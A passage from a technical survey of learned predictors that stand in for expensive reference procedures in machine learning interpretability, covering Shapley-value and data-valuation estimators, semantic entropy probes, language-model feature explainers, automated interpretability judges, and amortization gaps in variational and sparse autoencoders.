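Labels from an estimator called SGD-Shapley often had the lowest squared error of the three kinds tested, yet the predictor trained on them was less accurate than the labels themselves on all four measures. This happened because SGD-Shapley is biased. A label's expected squared error is $N+B$, where $N$ comes from noise and $B$ from bias, and training averages away only $N$. Labels with an error of 0.030 that is all bias therefore lead to a predictor with the same error, whereas the predictor's error can be close to zero if the labels have an error of 0.040 that is all noise. This means the labelling method with the smallest error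 may not produce the best predictor. KernelSHAP is also slightly biased, but its bias shrinks as the number of groups grows.

The same approach worked for data valuation, which estimates how much each training example contributes to a model's accuracy. Each random draw requires training a model with and without the example. With five draws for each of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the raw estimates correlated with the near-exact values at 0.58, and the predictor's output correlated with them at 0.81. If the sampling errors are independent of the true values, reaching 0.81 by sampling alone would take about 19 draws per image. On two tabular datasets, the benefit was small with 250 examples and grew as the number approached 10,000.

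Banzhaf values and LIME, two relatives of the Shapley value, were harder to predict. Banzhaf values give every group of features equal weight, and most groups contain about half the features. LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around the input, also relies on groups of about that size. Adding one patch to half an image often changes the classifier's output very little, so most images have tiny values and a few have large ones. The large values dominate the squared error, so a predictor can achieve a low error by fitting them and returning almost zero everywhere else. The trained predictors did roughly this, and their predictions had a lower squared error than the labels but ranked the patches within each image less accurately.

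Rescaling each image's labels to the same overall size improved the ranking but introduced some bias, because the scale has to be computed from the noisy labels. Shapley values are less affected by this problem because they must add up to the total change in the model's output. Patching effects have no such constraint, so a researcher should check how much their size varies between prompts before training on squared error.

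### Unstable labels for text

Estimates that researchers use routinely can be noisier than they look. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured this before training the text-classification predictor that *Beyond Surface Alignment* also describes. They explained a classifier's decisions on 500 Yelp reviews, repeating each explanation with five random seeds:

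| Method | Rank correlation between two runs | Words shared by the two top-five lists | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 groups | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 groups | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 groups | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 |
| 25 random orderings | 0.84 | 3.4 | 184 |

With 200 groups, a common setting, two runs on the same review shared only about one of their top five words. Agreement was worse on longer texts.

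Yang and colleagues used the 25-ordering method to label 25,000 reviews, which took almost 1,300 hours on one GPU at 184 seconds per review. They then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to predict a value for each word from the text alone. Its predictions had a rank correlation with held-out labels of 0.61 on Yelp and 0.42 on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with fewer than 10,000 labelled examples. A standard correction for noisy labels, dividing by the square root of the correlation between two labelling runs, raises these figures to about 0.67 and 0.48.

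Using three random orderings per review instead of 25 reached 0.60 on Yelp, almost the same as the predictor. Making the 25,000 training labels took 625,000 orderings, enough to explain about 208,000 reviews at three orderings each. The predictor therefore saves compute only if there are more than about 208,000 reviews to explain, or about 42,000 if 5,000 labels are enough, as the learning curve suggests. It is still useful where speed matters, since it takes less than 0.05 seconds per review.

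A trained predictor always returns the same answer for the same text, but retraining it can change its answers. When Yang and colleagues retrained their predictor on the same data with different random seeds, the rankings had a correlation of only 0.76 on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI. Low squared error also did not guarantee accurate rankings. On MNLI the predictor had a lower squared error than KernelSHAP with 8,000 groups, but its rank correlation with the labels was 0.42, compared with 0.74 for KernelSHAP.

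They also adapted FastSHAP to text, where it reached only 0.18 on Yelp and 0.23 on MNLI. They blame limited GPU memory, which forced them to use small batches and 32 groups per text. The resulting noise should slow training but not prevent it, so longer training might have helped. On images, Covert and colleagues found that FastSHAP and training on noisy labels were about equally accurate for the same compute, with FastSHAP slightly ahead at the largest budget. Training on labels is simpler and works with any unbiased estimator. FastSHAP's loss becomes less informative as the number of features grows, because values far from the true ones can score almost as well as the true ones.

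### Changes since 2025

Some recent predictors use much simpler models with better inputs. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) predicts how much each part of a prompt influences a language model's answer. Measuring this directly means hiding random parts of the prompt and recording how the probability of the answer changes. The paper's predictor, AT2, uses only the attention weights that the model computes while answering. It learns one coefficient per attention head, then scores each part of the prompt by summing the heads' attention to it, weighted by those coefficients.

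Training AT2 took 64,000 forward passes, from 32 random deletions on each of 2,000 examples. Fitting a separate model for each prompt needed at least 32 passes per prompt to perform similarly, so AT2 takes less computation overall beyond roughly 2,000 prompts. Each later prediction takes less than half the time of one forward pass. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, so a new task may not need new labels.

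AT2's training maximizes the correlation between predicted and measured effects within each example. This keeps a few examples with large effects from dominating the loss, but it leaves the predictions without a fixed scale. They can rank the sources within a prompt but can't show that a source mattered twice as much in one prompt as in another. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same design to image regions, also with 32 random masks per example and one coefficient per head.

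Other work extends FastSHAP's loss to new quantities. *InstaSHAP* (2025) adds terms for interactions between features, which a sum of single-feature values leaves out. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) predicts how much each training example contributed to a given prediction. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) explains neural operators, which are networks that take a whole function as input, such as the temperature across a surface. It trains one predictor on Shapley values calculated at several grid resolutions so that it works on different grids.

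ViaSHAP learns the prediction and its explanation together, so it needs no separate explanation step. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) extends it to models that handle many different tables. One risk of joint training is that the explanation can adapt to whatever is used to evaluate it. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates feature importance without access to the model under study, so it can't distinguish two models that give the same outputs on the available data but would give different outputs on altered inputs.

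Some quantities are also harder for a predictor to learn than others. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* trained predictors with a FastSHAP-type loss for eight definitions of an absent feature. The predictor found the most important feature in 90% of cases when absent features were set to zero, but in only 53% when they were filled in from examples with a different outcome. At 53%, errors in the predictor could account for some of the differences the paper attributes to the definition.

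### Choices before training

The safest choice is to label a random sample of the items the predictor will be used on, because training minimizes the average error over the sample. If an important type of prompt is rare, the researcher can label more prompts of that type and give each one less weight when estimating the overall error. In the experiments above, the benefits became substantial with a few hundred to a few thousand labelled items, depending on the quantity being predicted.

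**How precisely to label them.** A fixed budget can pay for a few precise labels or many noisy ones. For a linear predictor with $p$ coefficients, $n$ items and $m$ random draws per label, the error from having a limited sample is roughly

$$\frac{p}{n}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single draw and $\tau^2$ is the variance in the true values that the inputs can't explain. Take $p=100$, $\tau^2=0.01$, $\sigma^2=0.25$ and a budget of 50,000 draws. Labelling 2,000 items with 25 draws each gives an error of 0.0010, and labelling 10,000 items with 5 draws each gives 0.0006. Going all the way to 50,000 items with one draw each lowers it only to 0.0005.

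The formula favours many noisy labels, but it assumes that labels are unbiased at any number of draws, and KernelSHAP's labels are not. Covert and colleagues left open how best to balance the number of labels against their noise when training neural networks. Activation patching on a single pair of prompts has no random draws, so the choice doesn't arise there.

**Predictor inputs.** If two items have the same inputs but true values of 1 and 3, the predictor's best output for both is 2, however many labels it is trained on. The inputs should therefore include whatever makes the items differ, as long as obtaining it for new items takes little compute. Covert and colleagues started from the weights of the classifier they were explaining, which made training faster and more stable, and AT2 reuses attention weights from the original run. For patching effects, the attribution patching estimate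 is an obvious candidate.

The researcher needs to hold back one set of items for deciding when to stop training and another for the final audit. Labels in the first set can be noisy, because unbiased noise raises the expected loss of every candidate predictor by the same amount. The audit labels need to be more precise, because the researcher uses them to measure the size of the predictor's error. Both sets should consist of whole prompts. If a prompt supplies effects for 144 attention heads and the researcher splits those 144 results at random, the predictor will be tested on prompts it was trained on.

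## How accurate learned predictors have been on language models and on human judgements

Much of the evidence on training predictors comes from Shapley values, where a formula defines the right answer and more computation brings the labels closer to it. Researchers who study language models often want something less well defined, such as a description of what an internal feature responds to or a rating of how easily a person could understand it. Learned predictors exist for these too, but how accurate they look depends heavily on what the researchers compared them with.

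### Semantic entropy probes

A language model that doesn't know an answer often makes one up, and if someone asks again it may make up a different one. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, uses this to measure uncertainty:

1. Draw ten answers to the same question, with enough randomness that they can differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
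3. Calculate $H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$.

If all ten answers mean "Paris", however the model phrases them, the entropy is 0. If five mean "Paris", three "Lyon" and two "Marseille", it is 1.03. If all ten have different meanings, it is 2.30, the maximum for ten samples.

With the extra answers, each question takes five to ten times as much computation. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe to predict semantic entropy without them. The probe's input is the model's activation vector at the last token of a single answer, or at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. They first labelled each entropy "high" or "low", choosing the threshold that kept the values on each side as close as possible to that side's average. They then trained the probe to predict the probability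 of "high". The training sets were small, with 2,000 questions for short answers and 1,000 for full sentences. The questions came from four standard datasets, and the models dated from 2023 and early 2024, ranging from Phi-3 Mini to Llama-3-70B.

The measure of fidelity was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen high-entropy question above a randomly chosen low-entropy one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On short answers, the probes reached 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Probes that used only the question did slightly worse.

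These figures describe agreement with a coarse and noisy label. If a model gives one meaning 80% of the time and another 20%, the true entropy is 0.50, but all ten samples agree in about 11% of runs, and the measured entropy is then 0. A question with 100 equally likely answers has a true entropy of 4.61, but ten samples can give at most 2.30. The binary label isn't affected by this second error, because both values count as high, but it also omits real differences between uncertain questions.

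Some of the highest AUROC values probably came from a shortcut. BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, contains many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because their answers have so few possible meanings. On this dataset, the probes for Llama-2-7B were very accurate even in early layers, and Kossen and colleagues concluded that recognising a yes-or-no question was probably enough to achieve this. Calculating the AUROC separately for yes-or-no questions and for the rest would show how well the probes predict entropy without relying on this difference in format.

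They also tested whether the probe detects a change in the model's uncertainty when the question stays the same. For each question in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, they added a passage that made the answer easy to find. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy also fell, although its training data contained no such passages. This test is easier than ranking individual questions, because the probe only has to detect a large average shift.

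Probes trained to predict semantic entropy came close to semantic entropy itself at detecting false answers in some tests, but did not match it. They generalised better to new datasets than probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. They also save a lot of sampling. Labelling 2,000 questions to train them takes 20,000 extra answers, but each later question needs ten fewer. The sampling methods in the comparison all used ten answers, so the results don't show whether two or three would have been enough to match the probes.

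### Errors that semantic entropy misses

A model that has learned a common misconception may answer "Sydney" all ten times it is asked for the capital of Australia. The semantic entropy of its answers is then 0, the same as for ten correct answers.

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well semantic entropy separates correct from incorrect answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. Its AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.60 across four models. On Qwen2-7B it was 0.58, while a probe trained on labels of correct and incorrect answers reached 0.94. Even a perfect predictor of semantic entropy would have scored 0.58 on that model, because it would reproduce semantic entropy's own errors.

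Part of the gap may come from the design of the test. Each question has correct and incorrect answers, and the correctness probe uses the model's activations on one particular answer. Semantic entropy describes the model's uncertainty about the question, so it may barely distinguish two answers to the same question. But P(True), which asks the model how likely a particular answer is to be true, also did poorly on confident errors, scoring between 0.44 and 0.64 on TruthfulQA. On three standard datasets, it scored 0.93 to 0.95 with Qwen2-7B, about as high as a classifier based on the model's activations.

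A researcher studying how much a model's answers vary can therefore use semantic entropy as the reference. It helps find false answers only where the model's answers tend to vary when they are wrong. Testing this requires some questions with known answers.

### Language models that describe features

Li and colleagues' experiments on predicting patching results were part of a larger study, in which they also fine-tuned language models to describe the features of a sparse autoencoder and to predict the effect of removing part of a prompt. They call the model under study the target and the fine-tuned model the explainer.

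Describing a feature normally means collecting texts that activate it and having a language model summarise what they have in common. Li and colleagues trained an explainer model to write a short description from the feature's vector instead. The vector is inserted where a word's vector would normally go, along with a question such as "What does this mean at layer 12?" The training labels were existing descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B features, made the usual way and taken from the website Neuronpedia. The full training set had about 128,000 features per layer, and the test set had 50 others from each of 31 layers.

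They used two scores. For the judge score, GPT-4.1-mini rated how closely a description matched the label. For the simulator score, another language model used the description to predict where the feature would be active in a text, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the actual activations, multiplied by 100. The simulator score needs no label, so it also works for vectors that nobody has described:

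| Source of the description | Judge score, new features | Simulator score, new features | Simulator score, full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| Original label | 100 | 43.3 | – |

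The most useful comparison is with the third row, which involves no training. Copying the label of the most similar training feature scored 58.5, more than three-quarters of the explainer's 76.2. But the explainer needed far fewer labels, reaching 71% of its final judge score with 1,024 features per layer, or about 32,000 in total.

Accuracy also varied between target models. When Li and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B to describe its own features, its judge score was only 43.5, compared with 32.4 for copying the nearest label. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma scored 57.1.

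### Why Qwen failed on full activations

Qwen's simulator score was 4.5 points below Llama's on new features and 28.6 points below on full activations (the whole residual-stream vector at a token).

The new features came from the same sparse autoencoder as the training features, and many were probably similar to features in the training set. An explainer can do well on them by learning which directions correspond to which topics. Qwen could learn this from examples, even though Li and colleagues found almost no similarity between its activations and Llama's. What Qwen had learned was much less useful for explaining full activations, because a full activation combines many features and may not resemble any single training feature.

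Llama had an advantage because the vectors came from its own computation. Even without training, it scored about twice as high on full activations as the trained Qwen. Training raised Llama's score by only 6.4 points, although the untrained score is somewhat inflated because it uses the best of five attempts.

A test with a larger model supports this explanation. Llama-3.1-70B has longer activation vectors than the 8B model, so it needs a linear map to convert the 8B model's activations. When training started from a random map, the 70B model scored 12.6 on full activations. When Li and colleagues first trained the map to align the two models' activations, the score rose to 33.8. The judge score on new features rose less, from 63.9 to 74.1.

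A random split of the labelled features would have revealed little of this. A researcher who plans to apply an explainer to full activations needs to test it on full activations, and comparing it with the nearest-label method there is a good way to spot problems. That method lost to Qwen on new features but beat it by almost 18 points on full activations.

### Predictions that outscored their labels

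The trained Llama explainer's descriptions had a higher average simulator score than the labels it learned from (45.1 versus 43.3). This is possible because many of the labels are wrong. For example, one feature responds to phrases such as "rather than", but its label describes technical terms related to computation. The explainer described the feature as responding to comparisons and contrasts. As with the noisy Shapley estimates, training can average out such errors if most similar features have accurate labels.

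Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero. They attributed 43.5% of the cases to faulty or ambiguous labels and 11% to mistakes by the judge. Another 18% involved features that are active too rarely to describe well, and only about 27% were ordinary errors by the explainer. The judge score therefore understates the explainer's accuracy on these features.

The judge's score may also overstate the predictor's accuracy in other cases, because the judge gives full marks to a description that repeats a wrong label. Examining the zero scores can't find these cases. The simulator score avoids this problem because it doesn't use the label, but the simulator was trained on Neuronpedia descriptions, so some of the 1.8-point difference could come from wording that suits the simulator. A better test than either score would be to ask people to choose between the label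 and the prediction without telling them which is which.

### Predicting the results of interventions

For activation patching, Li and colleagues used pairs of factual prompts such as the Paris and Rome example, with a list of possible answers added to each. They patched one token position across a block of eight or nine layers at a time. An exact match means the explainer correctly predicted both whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be.

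The other task used multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: The answer is B", and the explainer had to predict the model's answer without the hint. The "changed or not" columns give F1 scores, which penalise both missed changes and false alarms:

| Explainer for Qwen3-8B | Patching: exact match | Patching: changed or not | Hint removed: exact match | Hint removed: changed or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
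| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 80.2 | 83.4 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained without the replacement activation | 59.9 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 73.9 | 58.1 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 24.4 | 8.9 | 44.4 |

Training made a large difference, but most of the patching accuracy didn't depend on the activation. An explainer given only the prompt and the patch's location lost just 4.1 points on exact match (second row). Location is informative because patching the subject of a sentence in an early layer usually changes the answer, while patching it in a late layer usually doesn't.

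Li and colleagues tried to limit this pattern by balancing the data, but much of it remained. Their published counts for Llama-3.1-8B are enough to calculate the accuracy of a simple rule that considers only the block of layers and whether the patched token belongs to the subject, the relation, the original answer or another answer option. For each combination, the rule predicts whichever outcome was more common in training. It would be right in about 75% of test cases, with an F1 score of about 74. The trained explainer for the same model scored 77.5 with the activation and 73.9 without it.

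A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters was only a few points better than a table with 16 entries at predicting whether the answer changes. Unlike the table, it also predicted what the new answer would be, and it got everything right in 48.6% of cases. But a high F1 score on this dataset is weak evidence that a predictor has learned how a particular activation affects the model.

The predictions don't save computation either. Once the activations are available, measuring the effect of a patch takes one forward pass. The explainer is about the same size as the target and needs a forward pass for every token it writes. Removing the hint and running the target again also takes little computation. For these two tasks, a prediction takes more computation than a full measurement, so making more predictions never leads to a saving. Feature descriptions are different because each label requires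 a search through many texts and further calls to a language model.

### Replacing people who judge images

Collecting human judgements is more expensive than any of these reference procedures. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) measured how well people could understand individual units, such as single neurons, in image-recognition networks. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct choices. More than 1,900 participants gave over 130,000 responses, covering 767 units in nine models.

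The experiments with human participants cost at least $12,000, or about $16 per unit. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues replaced the participants with a program that used LPIPS, an image similarity measure based on a neural network, to choose whichever new image was more similar to the strongly activating ones. The program's choices agreed with the participants' choices with an AUROC of up to 0.71 in the early layers of one network, and less well in later layers, where units tend to respond to more abstract content.

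A year later, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used a better similarity measure called DreamSim, whose developers had fine-tuned it on human judgements of similar images. Their method also uses the weakly activating images. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the new images with strong and weak activation, $E^+$ and $E^-$ the two sets of example images, and $s$ the average similarity between a new image and a set. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

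$$p=\sigma\Bigl(\alpha\bigl[\,s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\,\bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, while $q^-$ has 0.4 to both, the bracket is 0.3 and the estimate is above one half. The average over 20 such choices is the unit's machine interpretability score. The only parameter fitted to the interpretability data is $\alpha$, and Zimmermann and colleagues used just 5% of the rated units to set it.

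The machine score had a correlation of 0.80 with the human score across units. Each human score came from about 30 responses, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that the noise from so few responses would alone limit the correlation to 0.82. When they averaged the scores over the units in each model, the correlation rose to 0.98.

They then used the machine score to predict human scores for units that nobody had rated, choosing the 42 units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest in each of two networks. The average predictions were 0.99 for the highest group and about 0.6 for the lowest, and the scores from 236 new participants were close to these. Predicted and human scores had a correlation of 0.85 across units. Choosing the extremes makes a high correlation more likely, but the closeness of the predictions to the actual scores is strong evidence that the method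 works on new units.

Zimmermann and colleagues used a machine score instead of human participants to evaluate more than 70 million units in 835 models. Paying people to rate them, at $16 per unit, would have cost over $1 billion. But people had rated units in only nine models, so the results for the other models depend on the machine score being equally accurate there. A small human study on the models that differ most from those nine would be the most informative additional check.

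An earlier attempt to replace human judges with an automated test failed. Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, compared three methods for finding the important pixels in photographs of happy and angry faces. They showed 62 people only the pixels that each method ranked highest and measured how accurately people recognised the emotion. Guided backpropagation consistently helped people most. The automated test measured the network's accuracy on the same masked images. It produced no consistent ranking of the methods, and in some conditions the method that helped people least scored highest.

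One likely reason is that the automated test didn't use human judgements. It measured whether the network could still classify an incomplete picture, which can depend on cues that people don't notice. DreamSim had already been trained on people's judgements of how alike images look. The two studies were also designed to answer different questions, so the success of the machine score doesn't show that other automated measures of explanations are reliable.

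### Language models as judges of text features

The equivalent test for language model features uses short texts. In the intruder task that Paulo and Belrose (2025) used in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, a judge sees five passages of 32 tokens each and has to find the one that does not activate the feature. Guessing gives 20% accuracy.

Researchers compared their own answers with those of Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 56 features from sparse autoencoders for a small language model. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.85. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people agreed with each other at 0.87, while Claude agreed with one at 0.86 and the other at 0.69. These are good results for a judge with no training on human ratings of features. However, the human judges were the researchers themselves, and with only three to five questions per feature in the smaller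 set, the agreement between individuals is a rough estimate.

Claude usually rated features as less interpretable than the human raters did, so its scores would tend to understate the share of features that people can understand. A small set of human ratings would be enough to estimate the average difference and correct for it.

Cheaper judges were less accurate. The Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.84 for Claude and 0.64 for Llama-3.1-8B. Paulo and Belrose also tried a text-similarity model with 22 million parameters, which works much like the machine score for images, but its correlation was only 0.48. They suspect that it compares whole passages and gives too little weight to the particular words that activate the feature.

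The larger language models agreed with one another at 0.85 to 0.91 and with the human raters at 0.77 to 0.84. The models may share some mistakes, in which case averaging several of them would not bring the result much closer to human judgement. But the human scores came from only 10 to 20 questions per feature, compared with 100 for the models, so at least part of the difference in agreement is noise.

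### Scores that depend on the sample

Most automated scoring uses written descriptions of features instead of the intruder task. A language model writes a description of the feature from a sample of texts, and another model scores how well the description predicts the feature's activity. Researchers use these scores to compare sparse autoencoders and to choose features for further study.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a feature gets a similar score when someone repeats the procedure with a different choice at one step. They measured this by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value near 1 means that features keep their scores, and a value near 0 means that the variation between repeated scores of one feature swamps the differences between features.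 The results for Pythia-160M, a small language model, were:

| Change to the procedure | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random sample of activating texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Different collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Different model writing the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Same description in other words | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

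Simulation is the kind of score Li and colleagues used. In detection, the scoring model predicts whether a whole passage activates the feature, and in fuzzing, it predicts whether the highlighted words do. Purity measures whether the strongest activations all fit the description.

Drawing different example texts changed most of the scores. For simulation on Pythia, the choice of texts accounted for 59% of the variance, while the type of sparse autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. The ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another only slightly more than expected by chance, which for 250 features is an average of 0.4 features. Scores can legitimately vary between text collections, because a feature may be specific to computer code, for example, but a new random sample from the same collection should not make such a difference.

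van der Ben and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ratings, but unreliable scores can't agree closely with anything stable. In standard measurement theory, the highest possible correlation is the square root of the reliability. For detection, with a reliability of 0.18 across draws, that is about 0.42. Averaging 14 independent draws would raise the reliability to 0.75, if the errors are independent. For simulation and purity, the estimated reliability was so close to zero that averaging offers no such assurance.

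Averages over many features are much steadier than scores for single features. Across the four text collections, the mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69, even though the ranking of individual features changed. The average scores of Li and colleagues, which cover 1,550 features, are therefore more trustworthy than the score for any one feature. The intruder task was not among the scores tested, but its agreement with human raters suggests that it is more stable. A researcher can check the stability of any judge by scoring the same features on two independent samples of text before comparing the scores with human ratings.

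The main results for the three cases, with separate rows where the reference procedure differs, are:

| Predictor | Reference procedure | Predictor's input | Training data | Fidelity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy probe | Entropy of ten sampled answers | Activations from one answer or from the question | 1,000 to 2,000 questions | AUROC 0.7 to 0.95 for high or low entropy | Question format can give away the label, and entropy misses confident errors |
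| Explainer for features | Automated text descriptions | Feature vector and layer | Up to about 128,000 features per layer | Judge score 76.2, against 58.5 for copying the nearest label | Many labels are wrong, and a different model did badly on full activations |
| Explainer for patching | Activation patching | Prompt, location and replacement activation | About 13,500 patches for Llama-3.1-8B | Exact match 48.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 64.0% for Qwen3-8B | Location explains much of the accuracy, and predicting costs more than measuring |
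| Explainer for hints | Running the model without the hint | Question and hint | About 12,600 questions for Qwen3-8B | Exact match 83.4% | Predicting costs more than measuring |
| Machine interpretability score | People choosing between images | Similarities between images | One parameter, fitted on about 38 units | Correlation 0.80 per unit, with a noise limit of 0.82 | Human ratings cover only nine models |
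| Language model as intruder judge | People finding the odd text out | Five short texts | No human ratings of features | Spearman correlation 0.85 on 56 features | Scores are lower than human ones, and cheaper judges are less accurate |

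## The price of one shared predictor: sparse autoencoders and variational inference

A predictor can be less accurate than the reference procedure even when every training answer is exact. One network must handle all items, and the parameters that suit one item may not suit another. The resulting gap in accuracy is called the amortization gap. Researchers can measure it directly when the reference procedure searches for the answer with the lowest loss, because the same loss function can score both the network's answer and the best answer for each item.

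### Two gaps in variational inference

The term comes from work on variational autoencoders, models that generate data such as images from a short list of hidden numbers. Many settings of the hidden numbers $z$ could have produced a given image $x$, and the posterior distribution $p(z|x)$ describes how probable each setting is. The exact posterior is usually infeasible to compute, so researchers choose a simpler family of distributions, often a separate bell curve for each hidden number, and look for the member $q$ closest to the posterior. The search maximizes a score $\mathcal L[q]$, which cannot exceed $\log p(x)$, the log-probability that the model assigns to the image. Researchers can search separately for each image or train an encoder to produce $q$ for any image.

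Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the shortfall into two parts:

$$\text{amortization gap}=\mathcal L[q^*]-\mathcal L[q],\qquad \text{approximation gap}=\log p(x)-\mathcal L[q^*].$$

Here $q^*$ is the best member of the family for that image, and $q$ is the encoder's output. If the posterior has two peaks and the family contains only single-peaked curves, even $q^*$ fits badly, which creates an approximation gap. The amortization gap is the additional loss from using $q$ instead of $q^*$.

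To estimate both gaps, they optimized $q$ separately for 1,000 training images from each of two datasets and 100 from a third. The results are in nats, and a difference of one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability:

| Dataset | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| CIFAR-10 with simplified colours | 14.75 | 37.47 |

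The amortization gap depended heavily on the encoder's design. When Cremer and colleagues kept an MNIST model fixed and trained a new encoder with no hidden layers, the amortization gap was 43.2 nats and the approximation gap only 1.9. On Fashion-MNIST, widening the encoder's layers from 200 to 500 units reduced the amortization gap from 4.22 to 3.09.

But these figures come from training images, and large encoders can overfit. In a separate experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a model with a larger encoder and one with a more flexible family assigned similar probabilities to held-out images, but the score $\mathcal L[q]$ was much lower for the model with the larger encoder. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) recommends limiting the encoder's capacity for this reason. A researcher should therefore measure the amortization gap on items the encoder hasn't seen.

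### When one function can be enough

*Amortized Variational Inference* (Margossian and Blei, 2023) gives the conditions under which a single function can give the best answer for every item in a dataset. It proves that such a function exists for simple hierarchical models, in which each observation has its own hidden variable and only shared parameters connect the items. To produce those answers, the encoder must also be flexible enough to represent the function, and training must find it.

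Suppose each observation is $x_n=\theta+z_n+\text{noise}$, where $\theta$ is an unknown shared level and both $z_n$ and the noise have variance 1. The best estimate of $z_n$ is $\tfrac12(x_n-\bar x)$, where $\bar x$ is the average observation. If the average is 2, an observation of 5 gives an estimate of 1.5. Since $\bar x$ is the same for every observation, the encoder only has to learn a straight line, however many observations there are. In an experiment with 10,000 observations from a model of this kind, the encoder matched separate optimization in about a tenth of the time.

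In other models, two items can have identical observations but different best answers. Margossian and Blei tested a time series in which each hidden variable depends on the previous observation. An encoder that received only the current observation never matched the results of optimizing each item separately, even with a fairly wide network, but a small network that also received the previous observation did. In a hidden Markov model, where each hidden state depends on the state before it, every observation affects the estimate of every state to a different degree, so in general no encoder that sees only part of the sequence can match separate optimization.

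Variational autoencoders are simple hierarchical models, so a perfect encoder for the training images exists in principle. The gaps that Cremer and colleagues measured therefore come from limits in the encoders or their training. Sparse autoencoders are limited in a more basic way because their encoders usually lack a hidden layer.

### The encoder of a sparse autoencoder

Sparse coding is the slower calculation that a sparse autoencoder replaces. Let $h$ be an activation vector and $D$ a dictionary, meaning a matrix whose columns are the directions of the features. The code $z$ lists how active each feature is. For a fixed dictionary, sparse coding solves

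$$z^*(h)=\arg\min_{z\ge 0}\;\tfrac12\lVert h-Dz\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries, which favours codes with few active features. A solver such as FISTA starts from a code of zeros and corrects it step by step until the code stops changing.

A sparse autoencoder calculates the code in one step, $z(h)=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wh+b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training chooses $W$, $b$ and $D$ to minimize the average of the same loss,

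$$\min_{W,b,D}\;\operatorname{average}_h\Bigl[\tfrac12\lVert h-Dz(h)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z(h)\rVert_1\Bigr].$$

Sparse coding can choose any code for each activation, while the autoencoder must use the same $W$ and $b$ for all of them. For a fixed dictionary, the amortization gap is the loss of the encoder's code minus the lowest possible loss. Many recent autoencoders drop the $\lambda$ term and keep only the $k$ largest entries of the code, but the gap has the same definition.

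Like FastSHAP, this training needs no labels, but it can use them. In *Sparse Coding with Multi-layer Decoders using Variance Regularization*, Evtimova and LeCun (2021) ran FISTA on images and trained an encoder to reproduce the resulting codes. They then started FISTA from the encoder's output, which can reduce the number of steps it needs.

### An example with three directions

Suppose the dictionary contains the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and the encoder uses the same three vectors as its weights. Some current autoencoders tie their weights this way, including the one introduced in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026). Each latent, or entry of the code, fires if the dot product of its weights and the activation exceeds a threshold, and then outputs that product.

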